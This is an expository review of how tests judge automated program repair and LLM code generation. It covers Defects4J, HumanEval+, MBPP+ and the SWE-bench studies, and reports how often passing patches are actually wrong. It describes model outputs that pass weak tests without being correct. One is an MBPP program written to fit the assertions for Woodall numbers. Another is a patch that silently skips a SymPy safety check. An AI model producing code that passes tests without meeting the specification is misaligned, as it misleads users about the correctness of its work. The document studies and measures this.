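They tried this on 224 Defects4J bugs, using a test generator called EvoSuite. With the developers' tests alone, Nopol patched 42 of them. The researchers then ran all the generated tests on those patches, after correcting the expected outputs to match the developers' fixed programs. The tests exposed overfitting in 26 patches, of which 13 were incomplete fixes and 19 introduced regressions, including 6 that did both. The researchers read the other 16 patches and found only 2 correct, so 40 of the 42 patches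 were wrong and the generated tests had missed 14 of those.

Adding generated tests during repair reduced regressions in 16 of the 19 patches that had them, and removed them in 6. As the small example suggests, it hardly helped with incomplete fixes, making two better and two worse.

The extra tests also turned one wrong patch into a correct one. The developers had fixed that bug by changing `fa * fb >= 0.0` to `fa * fb > 0.0`. Nopol had wrapped the faulty check in a second condition, `fa * fb < 0.0`. The two conditions can't both be true, so the code inside could never run, and the patch amounted to another deletion. With the generated tests, Nopol usually found `fa * fb != 0.0` for the outer condition, which has the same effect as the developers' fix.

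### Generated tests as a check on human judgement

Researchers evaluating repair tools on a benchmark have a human fix for each bug, which people using the tools do not. They can generate tests from the fixed program and get expected outputs that are nearly always right, even on inputs where the buggy program failed. Ye and colleagues ran about 4.5 million such tests on 638 Defects4J patches from 14 tools. All the patches had passed the developers' tests, and researchers had already judged whether each one was correct.

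| Earlier human verdict | Patches | Failed a generated test |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | 381 | 274 |
| Correct, same code as the human fix | 160 | 0 |
| Correct, different code but judged equivalent | 97 | 16 |

The generated tests exposed 72% of the patches that people had labeled as overfitting, but only 9 of 37 for Closure, a JavaScript compiler. Closure needs complicated inputs, which were hard for the generators to build.

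Of the 16 supposedly correct patches that failed, 10 were wrong, and their original assessors agreed. In two of them, the repair tool CapGen had inserted the right statement one or two lines too early, outside the `if` block where it belonged. The program then ran out of memory on some inputs, which is hard to foresee by reading the code. Three of the ten were Nopol patches that Yu and colleagues had also found to be wrong.

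The other 6 were wrong rejections. One test used a negative value for an accuracy setting, which makes no sense. Two patches threw the right exception from a different function, and one gave a result that differed in the last decimal place. In the other two cases, the human fix was imperfect. Ye and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 6 in 257, or 2.3%, but the 160 patches with the same code as the human fix were very unlikely to fail. Among the 87 patches that were correct but written differently, the rate is 6.9%.

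### Whether overfitting is less serious than it seemed

Some recent work is more willing to count a patch as successful if it passes the tests. Campos, Shariffdeen and colleagues (2025) did so in *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models*, where 13 language models wrote about 195,000 patches for bugs in four programming languages. Reading so many patches was not feasible, and they cited two studies in support of relying on tests. One, by Ouyang and colleagues, found that passing the tests correlates strongly with correctness. The other "concluded that overfitting may be less problematic than previously assumed". They also listed their reliance on tests as a threat to the validity of their results.

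A strong correlation can justify using test results to rank models, but the success rates may still be too high. The second study is *The Patch Overfitting Problem in Automated Program Repair* (Petke, Martinez and colleagues, 2024), as summarised in *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026). Ten repair tools ran on Defects4J, and after three hours 155 bugs had at least one patch. The median number of distinct patches per tool and bug was 2, and the mean was 6.71. For a representative bug, a developer picking patches at random would have to review only two to be confident of seeing a correct one, if one existed.

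That condition is essential. If a bug has $N$ patches of which $K$ are correct, the chance of finding a correct one among $n$ chosen at random is

$$1 - \binom{N-K}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}.$$

If one of two patches is correct, a developer who reads only one has a 1/2 chance of reading the correct one, and reading both makes it certain. If neither is correct, the chance is zero. The finding is that reviewing the patches takes little work, and it doesn't show how many of them are correct.

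The 2024 study has five authors, four of whom also worked on the 2026 paper, which states that overfitting patches outnumber correct ones. The 2026 paper tested six tools for detecting overfitting and found that choosing patches at random did better than each of them in 71% to 96% of cases. This result supports having a developer read the patches. Campos and colleagues cite the 2024 study as a reason to count patches without reading them, but the study doesn't support doing so.

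Language models might overfit less than the older tools that *The Patch Overfitting Problem* evaluated. According to Campos and colleagues, Ouyang's study found that they do. More recently, *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 832 Defects4J bugs. Depending on the model and the prompt, between 21.0% and 55.9% of repairs passed the developers' tests. Annotators then compared 812 sampled repairs with the developers' fixes and found 72.7% of the repairs faulty. At least 12 of the faulty repairs had passed every test, since that many were classed as tailored to the specific tests, a category that applied only to passing patches.

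The paper's figures also suggest that roughly four in ten passing patches were wrong in one setting, where each model was given the failing tests, predicted which lines they would execute and wrote one patch per bug. Annotators judged 188 of the 261 patches sampled from this setting faulty, or 72%. Only 53% of all patches in the setting failed the tests, so about 19% must have been faulty but passed, compared with 47% that passed overall. With sampling error, the share of passing patches that were wrong could be anywhere from about three to five in ten. The annotators may have rejected some legitimate alternatives to the developers' fixes, which would make the estimate too high.

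If four in ten passing patches were wrong, that would be a clear improvement on Nopol, where 40 of 42 were wrong, but still too many to ignore. In Campos and colleagues' study, OpenAI's o3-mini had the best single-attempt result on Java bugs, at 48.5%. If the same share of those patches were wrong, the rate of correct repair would be about 29%.

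## HumanEval and MBPP: what additional tests found

HumanEval and MBPP, both from 2021, are widely used sets of short Python problems. A language model reads a description and writes a function, which counts as correct if it passes the problem's tests. Although the model writes new code here, tests are used to judge repaired programs in the same way, and researchers also build repair tasks from these problems, as Rainone and colleagues did with MBPP. The problems are small enough for other researchers to write many more tests and regrade the same programs.

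### How people wrote the original tests

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 problems, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They wrote the problems by hand because their models had trained on much of GitHub, which contains solutions to many published problems. Each problem has a function header, a description, a reference solution and tests, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) count 9.6 in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*. Four problems have over 100 tests each because they compare the program with the reference solution on random inputs. Without those four, the average is 7.3.

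MBPP is larger than HumanEval and has fewer tests per problem. For *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), Austin, Odena and colleagues collected its 974 problems from crowd workers with a basic knowledge of Python. Each worker wrote a short problem statement, a self-contained function that solved it and three test cases. Workers were instructed to write a description that a person could turn into code without further questions, and not to print results. The second instruction probably explains why the tests in the scalene task don't check printed output.

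The researchers used a program to confirm that every reference solution passed its own tests, but an incorrect solution would also pass if it and its tests were based on the same misreading of the specification.

Austin and colleagues then inspected part of the collection by hand and produced an edited set of 426 problems. They made sure that each problem had a conventional function header, an unambiguous description and tests that matched the description. Of 100 problems that appear in both versions, they had changed the description, the tests or both in 71. Their largest model solved 63 of the 100 in their original form and 79 in their edited form.

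This editing mostly dealt with unclear tasks and tests that rejected correct programs, and did little about coverage gaps. The researchers examined 38 problems that a model had solved in only one of the two versions. The tests had changed in 14 of these problems, but only 2 of the 14 had gained a test. The other changes included comparing decimal numbers approximately and ignoring the order of items where it didn't matter.

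In two other problems, the editors removed a requirement from the description, such as the use of a regex. Uniyal, Singh and colleagues (2024) did the same in MBUPP, their adaptation of MBPP, by deleting instructions that the assertions don't evaluate. Deleting an untested requirement closes a coverage gap without adding a test, but deleting the mention of commas and dots from the colon-replacement task would change the task itself.

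### A warning in the original MBPP paper

Austin and colleagues already knew that three assertions could miss a requirement. One MBPP problem asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a given character from a string. Its tests remove "l" from `hello`, "a" from `abcda` and "P" from `PHP`. None of these strings contains the character more than twice, so a program that deletes every occurrence passes, and all the programs their best model wrote for this problem did that.

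To estimate how common this was, the researchers wrote harder tests for 50 problems. The model had 80 attempts at each problem. On 33 problems at least one program passed the original tests, and on 29 at least one also passed the harder tests. They concluded that about 12% of what they had counted as solutions would fail. But a problem counted as solved if even one accepted program was right, so the share of accepted programs that were wrong could be quite different.

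They also found a program written to fit the assertions. The problem was to recognise Woodall numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383. Only one of the three assertions used a Woodall number, 383, and the model's function returned true for 383 and false for everything else. Austin and colleagues thought such cases were rare, partly because showing the model three assertions instead of one helped it solve only three more problems.

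### How EvalPlus generates tests

Writing harder tests by hand for hundreds of problems is slow. Liu and colleagues automated it with a system called EvalPlus, which they used to turn HumanEval into HumanEval+. For each problem, it works as follows:

1. EvalPlus shows ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing test inputs, and asks for new inputs that are likely to expose mistakes. Three prompts give about 30 of these seed inputs.
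2. It repeatedly picks an input at random and changes it in a way that suits its type. A whole number goes up or down by one. A list loses, repeats or gains an item, or has one item altered. A string loses a piece, repeats a piece or has a piece altered.
3. It checks each new input against the problem's contract, a set of conditions that a valid input must meet, such as `assert n > 0`. Valid inputs join the pool and can be changed again. The aim is 1,000 additional inputs within an hour.
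4. It runs the model's program and the reference solution on every input and rejects the program if their outputs differ.

The two sources of inputs complement each other. ChatGPT can produce inputs with a required structure, such as palindromes, which random changes would rarely create. But it was too slow and expensive to produce thousands of inputs, whereas changing an existing input takes almost no time or money.

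The contracts prevent tests from rejecting correct programs. If a description covers only positive numbers, two correct programs can return different results for −5, so comparing them on that input would be unfair. Ye and colleagues had this problem when a generated test used a negative accuracy setting. Liu and colleagues wrote contracts by hand for 83 of the 164 problems.

HumanEval+ has an average of 764 tests per problem, about 80 times as many as HumanEval. Individual problems have from 12 to 1,100 tests.

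### A sorted list that loses its order

HumanEval problem 58 asks for the elements that two lists have in common, without repeats and in sorted order. ChatGPT wrote a program that works like this:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    common_elements = list(set(l1).intersection(l2))
    common_elements.sort()
    return list(set(common_elements))
```

The third line of the function undoes the sorting, because a Python set doesn't keep its elements in sorted order. The program still passed HumanEval's tests. It correctly returns `[2, 3]` in a test with the lists `[5, 3, 2, 8]` and `[3, 2]`, and `[2, 3, 4]` in another test.

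These answers come out in order by luck. The standard version of Python stores a small set in a table with eight slots, and a small positive number normally goes into the slot given by its remainder after division by 8. Converting the set to a list reads the slots from first to last, so 2, 3 and 4 come out in ascending order, but 8 goes into slot 0 and comes out first.

EvalPlus generated a test in which both lists are `[6, 8, 1]`. The correct answer is `[1, 6, 8]`, but the program returns `[8, 1, 6]`. Nothing in the description suggests treating 8 differently from 4, so a tester who picked one example from each input class could easily have missed this fault. Testing many varied inputs is a good way to find it.

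### Score drops and ranking changes

Liu and colleagues tested 26 language models, and almost every score fell with the additional tests. The table gives the results for four of them, each of which wrote one program per problem. The counts are calculated from the paper's percentages and HumanEval's 164 problems.

| Model | Passed HumanEval | Passed HumanEval+ | Newly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 145 (88.4%) | 125 (76.2%) | 20 |
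| ChatGPT | 120 (73.2%) | 104 (63.4%) | 16 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 120 (73.2%) | 106 (64.6%) | 14 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 117 (71.3%) | 110 (67.1%) | 7 |

About one in seven of the GPT-4 programs that passed the original tests failed the additional ones, compared with one in seventeen for Phind-CodeLlama. So the gaps in the original suites inflated some models' scores more than others.

Liu and colleagues stress that both CodeLlama models, WizardCoder and Phind-CodeLlama, overtook ChatGPT on the additional tests after doing no better than it on the original ones. But WizardCoder led by only two problems. When the researchers instead drew 200 random programs per problem, ChatGPT's average pass rate was higher than WizardCoder's on both HumanEval (69.4% against 61.6%) and HumanEval+ (62.5% against 54.5%). Phind-CodeLlama was ahead of ChatGPT on both, so with random samples the additional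 tests did not change the order of the three models. The evidence for the fall in scores is much stronger than the evidence for the change in order.

### Which of the additional tests mattered

Running hundreds of tests on every program takes time, so Liu and colleagues also looked for small subsets that would do nearly as well. They tried three criteria. A subset had to reach every branch that the full suite reached, kill every mutant of the reference solution that the full suite killed, or reject every wrong program that the full suite rejected, counting only programs from models other than the one being evaluated. An algorithm built each subset by repeatedly adding the test that met the most remaining requirements.

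GPT-4's 20 newly rejected programs show how much each criterion preserved:

| What the subset preserves | Average tests per problem | GPT-4 programs newly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Branch coverage | 11.3 | 4 |
| Killed mutants | 11.4 | 9 |
| Rejections of other models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 16 |
| All three | 16.1 | 17 |
| Everything (the full suite) | 764.1 | 20 |

Reducing the suite while preserving branch coverage kept only a fifth of the full suite's additional rejections. Preserving mutant kills kept more than twice as many with almost the same number of tests. Choosing tests that caught other models' mistakes worked best. ChatGPT's results follow the same order. Used separately, branch coverage led to the rejection of 3 of its 16 programs, mutant kills 6, and other models' mistakes 13.

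This suggests that models often make the same mistakes, and that a designer can improve a test suite with little effort by collecting wrong programs and adding tests that reject them. But these tests reliably catch only mistakes like those already seen, and a new model may make others.

### Errors inherited from reference solutions

Because EvalPlus takes its expected outputs from the reference solution, it inherits any errors there. HumanEval problem 124 asks whether a date is valid. Its original reference solution contained these lines:

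```python
if month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the condition is true for any day above 30 in any month, and the function rejects 31 December 1999. The condition needed brackets around `day < 1 or day > 30`. None of HumanEval's own tests exposed the mistake.

If EvalPlus had kept this solution, every test it added for the last day of a 31-day month would have required the wrong answer.

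Liu and colleagues avoided this by rewriting all 164 reference solutions and comparing the new versions with the originals. They found defects in 18 (11%) of the originals. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled special cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. But comparing two versions finds only the errors they don't share. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, found a defective MBPP program that passed the expanded tests in MBPP+ because the reference solution had the same defect.

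Farrag also checked disputed programs against their written requirements instead of relying on the stronger tests. Of the programs the audit had set aside, 19 were defective. For 8 others, the requirement didn't specify which inputs or answers were allowed, and for 3, the tests had the wrong expected output. Failing an expanded suite is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that a program is wrong.

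### The colon-replacement task and MBPP+

MBPP+ applies the EvalPlus method to MBPP, with corrected reference solutions and many more tests. EvalScope's *MBPP-Plus* lists 378 problems, so well over half of the original 974 have no expanded tests. Rainone and colleagues used the original assertions, so the expanded tests could not have affected their results.

The EvalPlus method could miss a repair that replaces only spaces if the seed inputs, like the three original tests, contain only letters and spaces. From `Probass Curve Audio`, the method can remove a piece to get `Probass Audio`, repeat a piece to get `Probass Curve Curve Audio`, alter a piece in similar ways, or reuse fragments of earlier inputs. None of these steps introduces a comma or a dot, so a thousand generated tests could all consist of letters and spaces, and the faulty repair would pass every one.

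A single seed such as `a,b` would expose the faulty repair. ChatGPT would probably supply one, because its prompt would include a reference solution that names all three characters. But the method doesn't list the input classes in the description and check that the tests include each of them. For this task, three tests chosen from the description are better than a thousand variations on seeds that miss an input class.

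The stronger tests seem to make a large difference to repair results. In Farrag's study, six models judged whether short programs met their requirements and proposed fixes for those they rejected. When the models correctly rejected a buggy MBPP program, 98.0% of their fixes passed on problems with only the original assertions, compared with 68.0% on problems with MBPP+ tests. The two sets contain different problems, so the tests may not account for the whole difference.

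The need for better tests has also influenced which benchmarks researchers use. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies whether a debate between AI models helps a weaker model judge answers, which requires tasks with reliable verdicts. The researchers found most available benchmarks either too easy for current models or unreliably labelled, so for code they chose CodeContests+, which has new tests written by a language model for an existing set of competition problems.

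### An audit that changed verdicts in both directions

In *CodeAssay*, Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) built a new Python benchmark and audited it before release. The results concern their own tasks, not HumanEval or MBPP, but they show how many gaps can remain in test suites that specialists write today.

One of the researchers, who had written none of the tasks, audited each one by trying to break the reference solution, looking for tested behaviour that the description didn't mention, and trying to write wrong programs that would pass. The auditor wrote a wrong program that passed for 59 of the initial 138 tasks (43%). In 28 tasks, the tests required something that the description didn't state, which can make them reject correct programs. The researchers dropped three tasks and repaired the rest, which raised the number of assertions in the remaining 135 from 814 to 1,242.

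They then took the programs that seven models had written for those 135 tasks, each under two prompts, and graded them with both the old and the new tests. Of the 1,890 verdicts, 83 changed from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass. The overall pass rate barely moved, from 91.0% to 91.2%, because the two kinds of error had almost cancelled out. Under the standard prompt, the gap between the best and worst models roughly doubled, from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points.

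Errors in the tests can therefore hide real differences between models. However, the models wrote their programs from the repaired descriptions, so some of the 87 may have failed the old tests only because those tests were written for an earlier version of the task.

The audited suites for the final 185 tasks still have gaps. They execute 98.5% of the statements and 97.0% of the branches in the reference solutions, but kill only 82.6% of 4,008 mutants. The subset of tests used to grade models kills 74.8%. Siddeeq and colleagues didn't remove equivalent mutants, so the true mutation scores are somewhat higher.

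### Assertions that never ran

Farrag's study, from November 2026, replicates earlier work by Jin and Chen, who had found that asking language models to explain and fix code made them reject more correct programs. Jin and Chen had released pairs of correct and buggy programs, 533 of them based on MBPP. Farrag discovered that the MBPP tests in that release had never run. The mistake was in their release and not in the original MBPP. Each test file had this form, shown here for the absolute-value function:

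```python
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate(3) == 3
    assert candidate(7) == 7
    assert candidate(-4) == 4
```

This code only defines a function called `check`. Its assertions run only when another line calls the function, as in `check(absolute)`, and that line was missing. Every program that loaded without an error therefore passed, including all 533 copies of the correct programs and 252 of the buggy ones. Once Farrag added the call, 507 of the supposedly correct copies passed and none of the buggy ones did.

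The mistake was easy to overlook because the results looked plausible. All the correct programs passed, and the other 281 buggy programs failed because they didn't load. Checking that each suite rejects at least one program that loads but gives wrong answers would have exposed the problem.

Jin and Chen had proposed a filter that uses tests to overturn a model's rejection of a program. When Farrag reran it with the uncalled MBPP assertions, the filter overturned 8 correct rejections of buggy programs, compared with none when the assertions were called.

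Farrag then audited the programs in the release, using HumanEval+ and MBPP+ where possible, and kept 424 as correct. Of those, 164 were Java translations of HumanEval solutions. Later checks showed that 79 of these were defective too. In 29 of the 79, the only fault appeared at a numeric limit, for example when a whole number was too large for the program to store. Other faults appeared with inputs such as negative or fractional numbers, text with non-English characters and lists with repeated values.

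Farrag found many of these defects by examining every program labelled correct that at least one reviewing model had rejected when asked to explain and fix it. This added 39 defective programs to those already known, and in 29 cases a model had named the actual defect. After Farrag corrected the labels, the models' apparent rate of wrongly rejecting correct programs under that prompt fell from 16.0% to 5.9%. Because the search concentrated on rejected programs, any defective program that all six models accepted is probably still labelled correct.

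## SWE-bench: tests taken from pull requests

Unlike HumanEval and MBPP, SWE-bench takes its tasks from real bug reports and feature requests in large Python projects, and it uses tests written by the developers who resolved them. Those developers wanted to confirm that their own fix worked and had little reason to write tests that would catch someone else's faulty fix.

### From a pull request to a task

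Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, a site where users report a bug or request a feature by opening an "issue". A developer with a solution submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the code that often includes new tests. If the maintainers accept the changes, they merge them into the project.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, turned merged pull requests into benchmark tasks. They began with about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular projects, and then worked through four steps:

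1. They kept the merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed at least one test file, which left 11,407.
2. They split each pull request in two by file name. Changes to test files became the test patch, and all other changes became the gold patch, which is the reference solution.
3. They took the project as it stood before the pull request, applied the test patch and ran every test in the files it had changed. Then they applied the gold patch and ran the same tests again.
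4. They kept a task only if at least one test failed the first time and passed the second time. They dropped tasks whose first run suggested that a test used a function introduced by the gold patch, since a model could not guess that function's name.

This left 2,294 tasks, each with two lists of tests. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests failed before the gold patch and passed after it, so they represent the issue. The PASS_TO_PASS tests passed both times and represent existing behaviour that a repair should preserve. The median task has one FAIL_TO_PASS test and 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests, for a project of about 400,000 lines.

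The model receives the issue text and the project's code from before the fix, but neither the tests nor the gold patch. SWE-bench counts the issue as resolved if every test on both lists passes with the model's patch. Martinez and Franch (2026) point out in *What's in a Benchmark?* that older repair benchmarks supplied tests that exposed the bug. GenProg and the small models that Rainone and colleagues trained could keep editing until their tests passed. A system can't do that with SWE-bench's hidden tests, so a wrong patch that passes them usually reflects a mistake that the tests happen to miss.

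### Why a test for one fix accepts others

The fourth step guarantees only that the tests reject the original buggy program and accept the one with the gold patch. It does not show how the tests would judge any other program. In mutation testing terms, the suite has killed one altered copy of the correct program, and nobody has tried it on any others.

Tests that let some bad fixes pass are less of a problem for the project itself than for SWE-bench. A developer usually adds a test to show that the reported problem is gone and to catch it if it comes back. The tests don't have to rule out every bad fix, because the maintainers can also read the code before they merge it, whereas SWE-bench relies on the tests alone.

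OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The function `kernS`, which turns text into an algebraic expression, crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The pull request added one assertion, which tests exactly that text. A patch that handles this text but mishandles similar ones would pass.

Tests of this kind can also reject correct solutions. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn asked why a function ignored its `copy` parameter. The developers decided to retire the parameter, and their test requires a warning with the specific wording they chose while discussing the pull request. A model would fail if it made the parameter work or worded the warning differently.

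### Human screening in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task on whether the issue text was too vague and whether the FAIL_TO_PASS tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three reported a severe problem on either question or flagged another major fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI chose 500 of the rest, favouring the harder ones, and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. The best result for its model GPT-4o was 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original.

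Both questions were about tasks that treat a model unfairly, not tests that accept invalid solutions, although developers could mention in a free-text box that tests were easy to game. The `kernS` task received the best possible rating for its tests, with the comment that they "will cover all possible solutions", which is true in the sense that any correct solution should pass. In Staats and colleagues' terms for oracles, the developers had checked the tests for completeness but not for soundness.

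Adding the missing question might not have been enough. *UTBoost* (2025), which later found insufficient tests in 26 of the 500 tasks, notes that even experienced engineers struggle to tell whether an issue's tests are comprehensive.

Verified still became the main benchmark for repair systems. Martinez and Franch counted 133 entries by September 2025, the best scoring 76.8%. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) reports that OpenAI has since recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, because models were increasingly likely to have seen the Verified tasks in training.

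### The 251 SWE-agent patches

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) read patches by SWE-agent running on GPT-4. SWE-agent lets a language model explore and edit a project through commands. The published results listed 286 of the 2,294 issues (12.47%) as resolved, and according to the test logs, every test had passed for 251 of them. Three of the researchers independently compared each of the 251 patches with the gold patch and the issue, and discussed any disagreements.

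Different versions of this study attribute 12.75%, 24.70% or 31.08% of the patches to weak tests. The figures come from two rounds of classification, the second of them in a master's thesis, Aleithan (2025), in *SWE-Bench+*:

| Verdict on the patch | October 2024 paper | March 2025 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect fix | 32 (12.75%) | 19 (7.57%) |
| Incomplete fix | 37 (14.74%) | 33 (13.15%) |
| Changed different files or functions | 9 (3.59%) | 10 (3.98%) |
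| Subtotal attributed to weak tests | 78 (31.08%) | 62 (24.70%) |
| Issue or comments gave away the solution | 82 (32.67%) | 84 (33.47%) |
| Correct | 91 (36.25%) | 105 (41.83%) |

So 12.75% counts only the patches that the 2024 paper called incorrect. The 31.08% adds those that were incomplete or in a different place, and 24.70% is the same total after reclassification. *Revisiting SWE-Bench*, the conference version of the study, repeats the 31.08%. (The thesis prints 7.75% for its 19 incorrect fixes, apparently by swapping two digits.)

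The later total is probably the better one to quote, but both may be too high because the researchers relied heavily on comparing patches with the gold patch. Their example of a change in a different place comes from the plotting library Matplotlib, where the model edited `cbook.py` and the developers had edited `_axes.py`. That alone doesn't make the patch wrong, because a programmer can often fix a crash either in the function that fails or in the code that calls it.

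The best-known result of the 2024 paper is that SWE-agent's success rate fell from 12.47% to 3.97% once the researchers removed suspicious patches. *Agentic Software Engineering* cites this as evidence of "widespread weak or cosmetic solutions". But weak tests account for only 78 of the 195 patches behind the fall. Another 82 had help from the issue or its comments, which doesn't make them wrong, and the logs of the remaining 35 did not confirm that all the tests had passed. Removing only the 78 from the 251 patches with confirmed passes leaves 173, a success rate of 7.5%.

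Screening for unfair tasks also seems to have removed some weak tests. On the Verified tasks, 112 of SWE-agent's patches passed, and Aleithan attributes 19 of those passes (17.0%) to weak tests.

### Existing tests that SWE-bench did not run

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied three stronger systems on Verified: CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands. Together they had produced 877 passing patches.

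SWE-bench takes both of its test lists only from the test files that the pull request changed. A large project has many other test files, and a patch can break behaviour that they check. The researchers first ran all of the project's test files on every patch. They counted a patch as wrong if it failed a test that the gold patch passed, ignoring unstable tests and tests of coding style.

| System | Patches that passed SWE-bench | Failed another existing test | Success rate before | Success rate after |
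|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 | 62.2% | 57.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 | 53.0% | 49.2% |

Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed. One of them, by CodeStory, changed how the web framework Django encodes a user's session data in an older format. It failed an existing test of the matching decoder, so the encoder and decoder were apparently no longer compatible.

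The projects' developers had already written the tests that catch these 68 patches, so a benchmark designer can close this part of the gap just by running them.

### Generating tests that separate two patches

Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff to find wrong patches that pass every test in the project. It applies differential testing to the model's patch and the gold patch. This is hard in a large project because neither patch affects most of the code, so a test of a randomly chosen function would almost never show a difference.

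PatchDiff runs the project's tests and records the chains of function calls that reach the changed code. From these it selects up to ten functions that the tests call directly, preferring those closest to the change. For each function, it gives GPT-4o mini both patches, the relevant code and example calls, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. The model gets ten attempts. If a test fails with both patches, the model has up to two rounds to correct it. PatchDiff then runs each remaining test 20 times with each patch, and keeps it only if it always passes with one and fails at least once with the other.

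PatchDiff exposed a difference in 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), and 215 of those 260 had passed every existing test in their projects. Wang and colleagues also tried two general-purpose test generators on 133 of the patches. Neither found any differences, while PatchDiff found 56. Because of technical problems, one generator produced tests for only 3 patches and the other for 40, so the comparison is rather unfair to them.

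### A patch that switches off a safety check

One of the wrongly accepted patches is CodeStory's solution to a SymPy task, sympy-22714. SymPy normally simplifies an expression as soon as it creates it, but a user can turn this off with `evaluate(False)`. The issue reported that creating an ordinary point then caused an error:

```python
with sp.evaluate(False):
    sp.S('Point2D(Integer(1),Integer(2))')
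```

The error message was "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although 1 and 2 are real numbers. It came from this check:

```python
if any(a.is_number and im(a) for a in coords):
    ...  # stop with the error message
```

Here `im(a)` is the imaginary part of a coordinate. When the coordinate is 1, SymPy normally simplifies `im(a)` to 0, which Python treats as false. With simplification off, `im(a)` stays an unsimplified expression, which Python treats as true, so the check rejects every number.

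The developers replaced `im(a)` with `im(a).is_zero is False`. This asks SymPy whether the imaginary part is definitely not zero, which it can work out without simplifying the expression. CodeStory instead put the whole check inside another condition:

```python
if evaluate:
    ...  # the original check, unchanged
```

With simplification off, the program now skips the check altogether. There are four combinations to consider:

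| Coordinates | Simplification | Correct result | Buggy program | CodeStory's patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | On | Point | Point | Point |
| Real | Off | Point | Error | Point |
| Imaginary | On | Error | Error | Error |
| Imaginary | Off | Error | Error | Point |

The issue describes the case in the second row, which CodeStory's patch handles correctly. No test that SWE-bench ran required the error in the fourth row. PatchDiff generated one, which calls `Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)`, where `I` is SymPy's name for the square root of −1. The gold patch raises the error, but CodeStory's patch creates the invalid point.

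Yu and colleagues would call this a regression, because the buggy program handled the fourth row correctly. CodeStory's patch removes an unwanted error by skipping the code that raised it, as did the jKali patch that stopped a charting library from drawing pie charts. CodeStory's patch does everything the issue asks for, but it is wrong because the specification of a repository task also requires preserving existing behaviour that the issue gives no reason to change, such as rejecting imaginary coordinates.

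### Departing from the gold patch and violating the specification

A test from PatchDiff shows that two patches behave differently, but not which of them is right. Let $P'$ be the program with the model's patch and $G$ the program with the gold patch. The test shows that

$$P'(x) \neq G(x) \quad \text{for some input } x.$$

The model's patch is wrong only if $x$ is a valid input and $P'(x) \notin S(x)$, where $S(x)$ is the set of allowed outputs. A patch can differ from the gold patch without being wrong if the specification allows several outputs, the input is invalid, or the gold patch makes a change unrelated to the issue.

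Wang and colleagues therefore sampled 77 of the 260 patches and judged each from the issue text, the two patches, the project's tests and the generated tests. One researcher made the judgements and consulted a second on doubtful cases. Neither was a maintainer of these projects. METR later recruited such maintainers to review patches for its study *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026).

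They found 22 of the 77 patches wrong. Eleven were regressions like the SymPy patch, and six were incomplete fixes. One incomplete fix was for a scikit-learn clustering method that crashed when a user set its `min_samples` parameter to a fraction between 0 and 1. Some fractions still caused an error after LearnByInteract's patch, so this patch, unlike the SymPy one, violates the issue text.

Three more patches fixed the bug but added an unrelated harmful change. One, for Django, repeated a line that adds an item to a list, so the list contained duplicates. The remaining two patches had plain coding errors, such as catching a type of exception that the program had not defined. The tests never executed the faulty lines, so a code coverage report would have marked them as unexecuted.

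Only 4 patches were clearly correct. For two of them, the generated test used a meaningless input, and for the other two, the difference came from a change in the gold patch that did not help resolve the issue.

The researchers could not decide about the other 51. One concerned a Matplotlib figure that a user could not save with Python's `pickle` module because the figure was attached to a canvas (the object that displays it on screen). CodeStory's patch detaches the canvas before saving, and the figure still has no canvas after loading. With the gold patch (the developers' own solution), the canvas is available again. The issue doesn't say what should happen to the canvas, so nobody can show from the issue that CodeStory's patch violates the specification.

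Treating every departure as an error would distort the scores. Removing all the patches that PatchDiff flagged reduces LearnByInteract's lead over OpenHands from 7.2 percentage points to 2.2, but most of those patches are probably like the Matplotlib one, whose correctness depends on an unwritten requirement.

Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of the 877 passing patches were wrong, and that these patches raised the three systems' success rates by an average of 6.4 percentage points (6.2 in the paper's abstract). Of the 22 wrong patches in the sample, half had failed existing tests that SWE-bench never ran, and half had passed every test in their projects.

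The two kinds can be estimated separately. The researchers directly counted 68 patches of the first kind, or 7.8%. For the second kind, 11 of the 66 sampled patches that had passed every existing test were wrong. Applying that share to all 215 such patches gives about 36 more, or 4.1%, though the sample is so small that the true number could easily be 20 or 60. The total is about 12%, slightly more than the published estimate because it uses the full count of the first kind.

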